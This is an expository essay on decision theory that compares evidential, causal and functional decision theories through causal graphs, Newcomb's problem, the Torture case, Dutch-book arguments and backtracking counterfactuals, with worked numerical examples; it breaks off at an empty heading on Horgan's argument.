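# How causal order affects the counterfactuals used in decision theory

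## Decisions, counterfactuals and causal order

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. To compare two acts, the agent has to ask what would happen if it did each one. Philosophers call a claim about what would be the case if something were so a counterfactual, even when the "if" part may turn out true. Supposing an act changes some facts and leaves others as they are. Decision theorists disagree about which facts may change, and much of the disagreement is about the role of causal order, meaning whether a fact comes causally before the agent's act, after it, or neither.

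Suppose a blackmailer writes to Ruth, threatening to publish a secret of hers unless she sends him $1,000. He wrote because he thought she was the kind of person who pays. Ruth can ask what would happen if she refused, and the answer concerns what the blackmailer does next. But she may also think that if she had been someone who never pays, he would have seen no profit in writing and she would have received no letter. Does that count in favour of refusing? The letter has already come and is among the causes of her reply, so one might insist that she reason from her actual situation. One might also reply that her refusal and the blackmailer's estimate of her have the same source, and that she misdescribes the refusal if she imagines it without imagining that source.

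### Acts, states and expected utility

In decision theory, an act is something the agent can do, and a state is a way the rest of the world may be. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) adopts a framework in which an act and a state together fix a single outcome, and outcomes are what the agent ultimately cares about. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome; its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome.

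The credences have to reflect the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. Let passing add 100 to his utility and studying subtract 10, and let his chance of passing be 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40. The student's argument uses the same chance of passing for both acts, which makes not studying better by 10 whatever that chance is.

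### Two readings of "if I do A"

The agent needs the probability of a state if it performs an act, and this "if" can express either conditional probability or counterfactual supposition. The probability of S conditional on A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. It is the credence an agent would have in S on learning that A is true. In counterfactual supposition, the agent asks how likely it is that S would obtain if A were done.

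English marks the difference, roughly, with verb forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is hard to deny, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and a person who believes in a lone gunman will reject it. We evaluate the first by adding the supposition that Oswald didn't do it to everything we already know about that day, and the second by imagining that the day had been different and asking how it would have gone.

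The two readings can differ even in a simple choice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rational agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she were to take the $1 instead, she would be $99 poorer. Her taking the $1 would be evidence that such a stranger is nearby, but it wouldn't cause him to be there. In the exam case the readings agree, because studying correlates with passing only through its effect on passing.

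The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory warns that a person at the edge of a cliff should not suppose that she would have a parachute if she were to jump. Sensible people jump only with parachutes, so a jump would be good evidence that she had one, but it would not give her one. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it makes earlier facts different when the act is different. Ruth's thought that there would have been no letter also backtracks, though it looks much less foolish.

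### Causal graphs and the position of a fact

A causal graph shows what a supposition changes. It consists of variables and arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. To suppose that X has a certain value, one sets X to it, erases every arrow leading into X, and works out the consequences along the arrows leading away from X. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the method, calls this an intervention and writes it do(X = x). *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the discussion forum Less Wrong, illustrates it with the claim that more people would have gone to the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny. The season influences the sunshine, and the sunshine and the day of the week influence the size of the crowd. One keeps the day at Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny and recalculates the crowd, without concluding that it must have been summer.

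The same method applies to choices. Suppose that Ruth has a standing supper with her friend Tom. On the day, without speaking to each other, Ruth decides whether to cook and Tom decides whether to buy wine. Tom has known her for years, and he tends to buy wine if he thinks her reliable. Her character therefore influences both acts, and both acts influence the supper:

```
character → Ruth's act → supper
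character → Tom's act  → supper
```

In the style of Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, one can write the graph as four equations, with C for Ruth's character, R for her act, T for Tom's and S for the supper:

```
C := f_C(e_C)
R := f_R(C, e_R)
T := f_T(C, e_T)
S := f_S(R, T, e_S)
```

Each e represents everything else that affects its variable. The sign := replaces = because influence runs only from the right-hand side to the left. The intervention do(R = cook) deletes the line for R and replaces R with "cook" in the other lines. R appears only in the line for S, so only the supper can change.

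A numerical example shows how far this departs from conditional probability. Suppose Ruth gives even odds to being reliable. If she is reliable, she cooks with probability 0.9, and Tom independently buys wine with probability 0.9. If she is unreliable, both probabilities are 0.1. Conditional on cooking, her credence that she is reliable rises to 0.9, and her credence that Tom buys wine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Conditional on not cooking, her credence in the wine is 0.18. If she intervenes on her act instead, her credence in the wine is 0.5 whether or not she cooks, because intervening doesn't change the probability that she is reliable.

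The supper is downstream of Ruth's act because her act influences it. Her character is upstream because it is one of the causes of the act. Tom's purchase is neither upstream nor downstream; it varies with her cooking only because her character influences both. Other facts, such as the rainfall in Peru, have no connection with her cooking. A fact is upstream whenever a path of arrows leads from it to the act, even if the two also share a cause. For example, the blackmail letter is upstream of Ruth's reply because it prompts the reply, even though her character influences the reply and also encouraged the man to write.

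Isaacs and Levinstein use "upstream" more broadly, for everything that is not downstream, which would put Tom's wine and even the Peruvian rain upstream of Ruth's cooking. This doesn't affect their comparison of theories, because an intervention on the act changes none of these facts. But it obscures a difference between Tom's purchase and the letter. Tom's purchase is neither a cause nor an effect of Ruth's act, so she can imagine both having gone otherwise without denying anything she is responding to. She is responding to the letter, so if she imagines it away, she also removes the occasion for her choice. Philosophers dispute whether that makes the supposition illegitimate, but they can't state the dispute without distinguishing these two kinds of fact.

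*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) observes that an agent must be uncertain about a common cause before choosing for that cause to explain her own expectation that choice and circumstance go together. If Ruth were sure that she was reliable, for example, her credence in the wine would be 0.9 whether she cooked or not, and her act would tell her nothing about Tom.

### Newcomb's problem

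The best-known test of these distinctions is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

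| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

The causal graph has the same shape as the one for Ruth's supper, with the predictor in Tom's place. The choice cannot influence the prediction because it comes later. The prediction does not influence the choice either. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. To draw the problem with only causal arrows, they add a variable for the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, which influences both the prediction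 and the choice.

People who take one box and people who take both agree on this much. The argument for taking both needs another premise, which *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identifies as a usual assumption of causal decision theorists: a free decision is counterfactually independent of anything that does not lie in its future. If so, the agent's choice would make no difference to whether the million is there. The arrows show what influences what, but they do not establish this premise, because the claim that a deliberating agent should suppose an act by intervening on it is a separate one.

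In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into the box that was opaque, and the predictor fills it if and only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Because the agent sees the contents before choosing, MacDermott and colleagues add an arrow from the prediction to the choice. The prediction still shares a cause with the choice, but it is now also upstream of the choice, since the agent sees what the predictor did. The arrow means only that influence is possible. If an agent would take both boxes whatever she saw, her choice does not vary with the contents.

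Making the box transparent changes both what the agent knows and the causal position of the prediction, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one change for the effect of the other. Something can be causally upstream of an agent's acts without her knowing much about it. Her character, for example, influences what she does, but she may know little about it. If a theory gives different advice for the opaque and the transparent box, it takes further argument to show that causal order, rather than her knowledge, is the reason.

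Whether a fact is upstream or downstream also depends on what one sets. If one sets Ruth's character instead of her act, Tom's wine becomes downstream, and its probability is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the character one gives her. *Decision theory* similarly notes that in Newcomb's problem one can intervene on the agent's action, on the physical process that produces it, or on the output of the computation that process carries out, and that only an intervention on the action leaves the prediction unchanged. When Ruth thinks about being someone who never pays, she is likewise supposing something about a cause of her reply.

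The main theories of choice differ over which supposition an agent should make. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, so her credence in a fact that the act does not affect may still vary with the act she supposes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected effects and keeps the probabilities of all unaffected facts fixed. Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results wherever anyone computes or predicts that procedure. This is close to Ruth's thought that a woman who never pays would have had no letter to answer.

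## Holding fixed what the act cannot affect

EDT and CDT differ in how they treat the unaffected facts. Isaacs and Levinstein take a notation from Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* that reduces the disagreement to one term. Let K be a full description of the unaffected facts and C a full description of the downstream ones. The two theories then value an act A as follows:

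```
EDT:  V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)
CDT:  U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K)     × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)
```

The inner sum, over C, is W(A, K), the expected utility of doing A if the unaffected facts are as K describes. It is the same in both theories, and it lets the probabilities of downstream facts vary with the act. The outer sum averages W(A, K) over the ways the unaffected facts may be. Under EDT, the agent weights each K by the credence she would have in it on learning that she does A, while under CDT she uses her current credence in K.

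Only CDT needs the division into K and C. Moving a fact from K to C leaves V(A) the same, because Pr(K | A) multiplied by Pr(C | K, A) is Pr(K and C | A). The same move can change U(A), and with it CDT's recommendation, so a causal decision theorist has to know whether a fact belongs in K or C.

CDT's weights are also the probabilities that an intervention leaves unchanged. In Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, x is the value of the act variable, y is the values of the variables the act may affect, and z is the values of all the others. After do(X = x\*), the combination of x\*, y and z has probability P(x\*, y, z) / P(x\* | z). Summing over y gives P(x\*, z) / P(x\* | z), which equals P(z).

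K has to cover more than particular events. Suppose Ruth doesn't know whether her blackmailer will publish if she refuses. Her refusal influences what he does, but not whether he is the sort of man who carries out his threats, so K must include whether he is that sort of man. David Lewis, who gave CDT one of its standard forms in 1981, let K range over "dependency hypotheses". As Stern (2016) explains in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, each of these specifies completely how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Lewis gave a short proof that she cannot influence which of them is true. If she could, a hypothesis that took account of this influence would be true whatever she did, so she would have no influence over it. Stern accepts James Joyce's objection that people cannot form credences about anything so detailed,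 and he proposes coarser hypotheses, each consisting of a causal graph and a set of objective chances.

### When the two theories agree

Subtracting one formula from the other gives

```
V(A) − U(A) = Σ_K [Pr(K | A) − Pr(K)] × W(A, K)
```

If no act is evidence about K, every bracketed term is zero and the theories assign each act the same value. Many everyday choices are like this, or nearly so, which is why the difference between them went unnoticed for so long.

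The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the brackets add up to zero, and the difference also vanishes if W(A, K) is the same for every K. If Ruth's cooking were evidence about the rainfall in Peru, that would make no difference to either theory, because the rainfall makes her supper no better or worse. The difference can also vanish because positive and negative terms happen to cancel.

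Two theories can value an act differently and still both recommend it. Suppose Ruth's supper has a utility of 10 if she cooks and Tom brings wine, 6 if she cooks and he doesn't, 3 if there is only wine and 0 if there is neither. Her credence that Tom brings wine was 0.82 conditional on cooking, 0.18 conditional on not cooking, and 0.5 under an intervention. Cooking is then worth 9.28 and not cooking 0.54 under EDT, and 8 and 1.5 under CDT, so both theories recommend cooking. Now suppose cooking is a nuisance that lowers her utility by 7. Cooking is then worth 2.28 under EDT, which still recommends it, but only 1 under CDT, which now recommends not cooking. Evidence about K makes the recommendations differ only when the acts' effects are close enough in value for that evidence to change which act ranks higher.

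### Newcomb's problem in numbers

In Newcomb's problem the evidence is strong and the effects of the act are small. Let K say whether the opaque box is full, and let utility be money. The predictor's record gives the agent a credence of 0.99 that the box is full if she takes it alone, and of 0.01 if she takes both. Under EDT,

```
V(one box)   = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0     = 990,000
V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 =  11,000
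```

Under CDT she uses a single credence q that the box is full:

```
U(one box)   = q × 1,000,000
U(two boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead of one-boxing whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect that margin, but it does determine which act EDT recommends. One-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

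The value of q depends on what the agent expects to do. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, q is 0.5, and under CDT one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is almost certain that she will take both, q is close to 0.01, and the values fall to about $10,000 and $11,000. EDT then agrees with CDT about the value of two-boxing, but it values one-boxing, which she almost certainly won't do, at $990,000.

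### The argument for holding K fixed

The usual case for CDT's weights has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent's act cannot change K.
2. Advice about what to do should turn on what the act can change.
3. So K should keep its probability when she compares her acts.

The agent doesn't have to know what K is to follow this. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* assesses an act by what would happen in possible worlds where she performs it and the facts it doesn't affect are as they actually are, whatever that may be. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full in all such worlds or empty in all of them, so two-boxing gets her more money either way.

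An evidentialist can grant that the act does not change K. Someone who sees a barometer fall becomes more confident of a storm without believing that she has altered the weather. Likewise, when Pr(K | A) differs from Pr(K), the difference is in what the agent would have reason to believe.

The evidentialist will resist the claim that advice should depend only on what the act can change. The agent wants the million dollars, and she would want it just as much if she had nothing to do with its being there. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the choice between the theories as a choice between two natural aims. One can look for the act with the best distribution over outcomes, or for the act with the best distribution given that everything outside one's control stays as it is. They don't think it obvious from these descriptions that the evidentialist's aim is irrational. The causalist answers, as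 Gallow puts it, that one should do one's best to improve the world one is in. This is attractive, but it is hard to see it as an independent reason for the causalist's premise, since it is much the same claim.

The evidentialist replies that an agent who wants to know how well she would do by performing A should consider only possibilities in which she performs A. The probability of K among those possibilities is Pr(K | A). Using Pr(K) includes possibilities in which she does something else.

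One can also accept the conclusion without the causal premises. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz mentions philosophers who hold that a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. For such an agent, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) whenever K concerns the past, so she would take both boxes even under EDT. This would end the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, but only if she can reasonably ignore a record of 99 correct predictions in a hundred when the next prediction is about her.

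Gallow thinks that orthodox causalists hold too much fixed. An act can bring news that the world is a good one, and it can bring news that the act itself can make the world better. He agrees that the first kind of news is no reason to perform the act, but he thinks the second kind is. So on his view, news about K may count even though the agent cannot influence K.

### Conditioning on common causes

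Pearl complains that people who acted on conditional probabilities would avoid the doctor to be less likely to be ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. These examples are unfair to a careful evidentialist. A woman deciding whether to see a doctor already knows her symptoms, and given those symptoms, her decision to go is little further evidence about her health. Similarly, if she pushes a barometer's needle herself, its new position is no evidence about the weather.

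Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, treats this kind of answer as a general strategy, which he calls sophisticated EDT. Before comparing acts, the agent conditions on whatever confounds the correlation between act and outcome, typically a common cause of the two. Ruth's character, for instance, confounds her cooking and Tom's wine, and the correlation disappears once she takes her character as given. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" works in the same way. If a common cause leads to the act by giving the agent an urge she can feel, she can take the urge as given, and the act is then no further evidence about the cause. Eells used this to argue that an evidentialist should take both boxes even in Newcomb's problem.

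The agent should condition only on variables that his act cannot affect. If the student in the exam case took it as given that he will pass, studying would again look like wasted effort, because he would have held fixed something that studying influences. To choose what to condition on, he needs to know which variables are causally downstream of his act, so this approach still depends on causal order.

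The agent does not always know the confounder's value. Stern describes a case in which smoking causes cancer, but a gene that disposes people to smoke also protects them from cancer, and the two effects exactly offset each other. For example, his description fits a population in which half the people have the gene, and 80 per cent of those with it smoke, compared with 20 per cent of those without it.

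| | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Without the gene | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Conditional on the act alone | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Under an intervention on the act | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Smoking raises everyone's risk by 12 percentage points, yet smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. If a woman who enjoys smoking considers only the risk conditional on each act, she will think smoking won't raise her risk. She could instead work out the risk separately for people with and without the gene, but she would still have to combine the two answers, since she doesn't know which group she is in. If she weights them by her credence in the gene conditional on each act, she again gets 0.26 for both acts. She gets the right answer if she uses her present credence of 0.5, but she is then using CDT's formula with the gene as K. The tickle defence avoids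 this only if she has an urge or other sign from which she can learn what she needs to know about the gene.

Vassend's own objection, which doesn't involve Newcomb problems, is that it is sometimes clearly best to do something that has no influence on the outcome one wants, and that this can't happen under EDT. The reason seems to be that the overall probability of an outcome is an average of its probabilities under each act, and an average can't equal its highest member unless all the members are equal. Suppose a patient's credence in recovering is 0.9 if she does nothing and 0.5 if she takes a harmful drug, and she gives even odds to taking it. Her overall credence in recovery is 0.7. She would naturally say that doing nothing has no influence on her recovery and that the drug hinders it. But if "no influence" means leaving the probability of recovery unchanged, an evidentialist has to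 say that doing nothing does have an influence, because 0.9 is higher than 0.7. Holding a confounder fixed doesn't help, because the probability within each group is also an average.

The patient still gets the right advice, which limits what the objection can show. An evidentialist may say that her theory is about which probabilities to act on, not how people reach or express them. Vassend replies that a full theory of rational action should also explain why an act is the better one. He adds that if each side could justify its probabilities however it liked, EDT and CDT would no longer differ. He seems right about that, but his point is about explanation and will not persuade someone who wants only correct advice.

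### Managing the news

Lewis objected that EDT recommends managing the news, that is, choosing an act because it would be good news about things one cannot affect. He said that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational", and his example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the objection but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong example, because one can take one box without caring about news. An FDT agent, for instance, calculates expected utility with a formula of the same form as CDT's, but she leaves the prediction out of K because it depends on the output of her decision procedure.

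They offer a different case, called Torture. John's captors flip a fair coin in private. The captors will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds with a signalling light. In each round the light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads; otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to flash red in any later round. Afterwards his captors erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

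If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9, the reliability of the light. If he pays, the flashes over the two rounds are either red then red, or green then red. In the red-red sequence only the first flash is informative, so the probability of torture is 0.9. In the green-red sequence both flashes are genuine and support opposite conclusions, so the probability is 0.5. John doesn't know which sequence he is in, so his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying therefore lowers his credence in torture, and under EDT he should pay if he minds torture enough compared with losing a dollar or two. Under CDT he shouldn't pay, because he can't change how the coin landed. Under FDT he shouldn't pay either, because the coin doesn't depend on his decision procedure.

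Counting red flashes shows why paying is good news. Suppose there are 200 prisoners in John's position, half of whom the captors will torture. If none of them pays, the prisoners facing torture see red 180 times over the two rounds and the others see it 20 times, so 90 per cent of red flashes go to prisoners facing torture. If all of them pay whenever they can, the figures are 189 and 29, and the proportion falls to about 87 per cent. Half of them still face torture, but there are more false alarms. Paying now gives John evidence that he may have paid before, in which case the red light he sees now is no evidence that he faces torture.

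Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from the wealth of one-boxers, if it is any good, counts against EDT here, since payers are tortured as often as non-payers and have less money. It is doubtful how much weight this deserves; Weatherson (2024) remarks in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. The Torture case does have advantages over other examples, however. It involves no strange predictor, unlike XOR blackmail, which Isaacs and Levinstein regard as weaker evidence for the same charge. The tickle defence doesn't work against it either, because what matters is whether John actually pays, not what he feels beforehand. They concede that he might not pay if he could choose only an act that still looks best on the assumption that he has decided on it. But rules of that kind sometimes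 forbid every option.

The reasoning relies on a disputed view about self-locating belief, meaning belief about where or when one is. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, self-locating evidence should not affect credences about what the world is like. On that view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Of the 200 prisoners, 99 of those facing torture and 19 of the others see red at least once, and these numbers are the same whether or not they pay. His credence that he faces torture is then about 0.84 in both cases, so he will keep his dollar even under EDT.

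Most philosophers who work on the subject reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also give a version of the case that doesn't assume it is false. A second coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he can rule out every possibility in which no dim red light appears and use ordinary conditional probability on the rest. His credence in torture is then about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. The charge against EDT still holds, at least for agents who are sure they would act alike on both occasions.

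### Betting against a causal decision theorist

Some cases also count against CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average.

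Under CDT, he buys a box anyway. At least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so his credences that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and one of them must be 0.5 or more. If he holds that credence fixed, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. He regrets the purchase afterwards. This looks like Gallow's second kind of news, because buying a particular box is evidence that this box, and not the other, was the wrong one to buy.

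In a second version, the seller offers the day before to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses an argument by Arif Ahmed that bears on this case. Two-boxers appeal to the principle that an agent should not choose an act if he knows that some identifiable alternative would leave him better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports applying it to sequences of acts, and CDT appears to violate it there.

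Causalists can deny that anyone could predict them well enough, but the seller only needs to do better than chance. They can propose tossing a coin, but under ordinary CDT the buyer never strictly prefers this to choosing a box outright, and a seller who can see him toss the coin could respond by emptying both boxes. They can also revise CDT, or accept the loss and still hold that CDT is correct.

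Abram Demski argues more generally in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an act differs from her expectation conditional on that act, provided she thinks she might perform it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who finds each bet acceptable.

Suppose that a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem gives probability 0.1 to taking one box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, so one-boxing is worth $108,000 under causal decision theory. She expects to win $990,000 conditional on one-boxing. A bookmaker offers her a ticket for $2 before she chooses. The ticket is void if she takes both boxes. If she takes one, it pays her winnings minus $108,000, and she owes the difference if this is negative. She treats her later choice like any other uncertain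 event and values the ticket at 0.1 × (990,000 − 108,000) = $88,200, so she buys it.

As she makes her choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1. If she takes both boxes, the ticket is worthless, so she should sell. If she takes one box, the ticket's expected value under CDT is 108,000 − 108,000 = 0, so she should sell too. Either way, she has lost a dollar. The bookmaker needs no information that she lacks, and she has learned nothing between the two offers. If her conditional expectation had been lower than her counterfactual one, the bookmaker could have reversed the ticket.

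She will fall for this only if the second offer surprises her. If she expects it, she knows she will sell the ticket for $1 in any event, so she won't pay $2 for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer saw the same problem in a simpler scheme of theirs, in which the seller lets the buyer return a box for a fee, so they put the chance to opt out first. With that order, their buyer loses money even though he knows all the rules. Demski's argument covers more cases but proves less about an agent with foresight.

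A causalist may also say that the two valuations measure different things. Beforehand, the agent estimates how much she will have won if it turns out that she took one box. At the moment of choice, she estimates how much taking one box would bring her. On this view, a change of price between the two is not a sign of confusion. Demski himself is unsure how persuasive Dutch books should be.

The loss he can inflict is also proportional to the probability of the act. In Newcomb's problem, a convinced causal decision theorist may be certain that she will take both boxes. The ticket is then worth nothing to her from the start, and her credence conditional on one-boxing is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. She can still have a view about what would have happened if she had taken one box, and holding that view will not lose her money on any bet that is void unless she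 takes one box.

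## Counterfactuals that change the past

A causal decision theorist who has taken both boxes and left with $1,000 may wonder what she would have won if she had taken only one. The answer depends on whether she supposes that only her choice was different, or that something earlier was different too and led her to choose otherwise.

People often imagine a different past when they talk about ordinary events. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes describes a friend, Clare, who meets you at a café as arranged. It seems true that if Clare had not turned up, you would soon have had a text from her explaining why. To reach that conclusion, you have to suppose that some mishap kept her away and that she then texted you about it. This counterfactual backtracks, because the mishap comes before her absence. If you instead suppose that Clare's morning went exactly as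 it did until she reached the café, and that she then walked past the door for no reason, she would have no mishap to tell you about.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives two similar answers to the woman with the boxes, for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is never wrong:

- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would have won $1,000,000.
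- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take both, and she would have won nothing.

Gallow thinks many people can hear each of these as true. These judgments are consistent if the words "if she had taken one box" have two readings. On the backtracking reading, the prediction changes with the choice. On the non-backtracking reading, the prediction and the contents of the box stay as they were, even though an unfailing predictor would then have been wrong.

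*Two-boxing is irrational* points out an odd consequence of the non-backtracking reading. Before she chooses, the woman might say "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" and "If I took both, the predictor would have foreseen it." The predictor made only one prediction, and on this reading it is the same under both suppositions, so one of the two sentences is false, however good the predictor is. The paper calls this dubious as a claim about English.

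### Gibbard and Harper's formula

The choice of reading affects what an agent should do once counterfactuals enter the calculation of expected utility. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, proposed that she weight each outcome by her credence that it would result if she performed the act:

```
U(A) = Σ_O P(A □→ O) × V(O)
```

Here A □→ O means "if I did A, O would result", and V(O) is the value she gives to O. Under EDT she would use P(O | A) instead.

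Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, works through Newcomb's problem with values of 0 for winning nothing, 10 for $1,000, 100 for $1,000,000 and 101 for $1,001,000. If M is the proposition that the opaque box is full, then

```
U(one box)   = P(one □→ M) × 100 + P(one □→ not-M) × 0
U(two boxes) = P(two □→ M) × 101 + P(two □→ not-M) × 10
```

This doesn't yet favour either choice. Gibbard and Harper add a definition: a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if and only if it would obtain given one act exactly when it would obtain given the other. The money is in the box or not before the agent chooses, so they take M to be causally independent of her choice. P(one □→ M) and P(two □→ M) are then equal, and two-boxing is the better choice whatever their value, as it was under CDT.

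Now suppose that the prediction would have varied with the choice, and that the predictor would have been right either way. Then P(one □→ M) is 1 and P(two □→ M) is 0, so one-boxing is worth 100 and two-boxing 10. If the predictor would have been right with probability 0.99 either way, each act has the same value as under EDT. These values come from the same formula with a backtracking reading of "if", so Gibbard and Harper get CDT's advice only because they exclude such readings.

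Dorst thinks they have no right to do so. The agent is confident that the predictor has foreseen her choice. He argues that she couldn't be if she thought the predictor was often wrong in the nearby possible worlds where she faces the same choice, because for all she knows, she is in one of those worlds. He concludes that the predictor must be right throughout the nearby worlds, which makes the backtracking counterfactuals true.

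But one can be confident that a forecast is right without thinking it would have been right whatever happened. A host who makes a guest list from the replies to her invitations will be right about nearly everyone, but if a guest turned back at the door, that guest's name would still be on the list. Dorst's argument works only if the worlds in which the agent chooses otherwise and the predictor foresees it are nearer to the actual world than those in which the prediction stays the same and is wrong. A defender of the non-backtracking reading ranks them the other way round, and confidence in the predictor doesn't settle which ranking is right.

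His objection to the definition of causal independence is better. Suppose today is his only chance in life to visit the zoo. If he went, it would have been true a year ago that he was a year away from going, but if he stayed at home, it would have been false. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, this fact about last year is not causally independent of what he does today, even though he can't influence last year.

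The fact is about last year only in its wording, because it can't be a fact unless he visits the zoo today. According to Gallow, Lewis allows causal dependence only between distinct events, and this restriction would deal with the case. It also means that someone who wants to hold the past fixed must leave out "past" facts that include something later. A prediction can still be held fixed, because a predictor who writes "one box" on Monday has written it whatever the agent does on Wednesday.

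### Lewis's standard reading

Lewis gave the best-known defence of a fixed past in his 1979 paper *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. On his account, a counterfactual is true if, among the possible worlds where its first part is true, its second part holds in those most like ours. Likeness is vague, so counterfactuals have more than one reading, but he thought ordinary conversation favours one, which he called standard. On that reading, the most similar worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the supposed event, then diverge through some small change and continue in the usual way.

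One of Lewis's reasons was how people talk. They readily say what would have followed from an event, but they tend to change their wording when they reason back to its causes. For example, they say that if Clare hadn't come, something would *have to have* happened to her. Lewis took this change as a sign that backtracking needs a special context.

He also argued from likeness itself, giving great weight to the stretch of history over which two worlds match perfectly. A small change just outside the café is enough to keep Clare away, and it preserves hours of perfect match that a mishap at breakfast would lose. The rule doesn't mention past or future. Fernandes explains that philosophers value this neutrality because any difference in how past and future depend on the present should then come from the world, not from the rule.

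His third reason was that he explained causation in terms of counterfactual dependence. If we accepted that no storm would have been coming had the barometer not fallen, we would have to say that the barometer's fall caused the storm.

A two-boxer might offer these points as reasons to use the standard reading when choosing. The point about speech shows what people usually mean by counterfactuals, but not which answer about the boxes an agent should act on. The point about likeness helps only if the likeness rule is the right rule for choosing, and the length of a matching history doesn't show that it is. The point about causation connects the standard reading with what the agent can influence. But that is a reason to choose by that reading only if she should ignore whatever she can't influence, which is the causalist's premise from the previous section. Lewis's case is therefore circular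 when used to argue for two-boxing, though not as an account of what counterfactuals mean.

Gibbard and Harper needn't rely on ordinary English, since they can stipulate that □→ doesn't backtrack. That protects their formula from examples like Clare's text, but they still have to explain why an agent should care about the stipulated conditional.

### Horgan's argument

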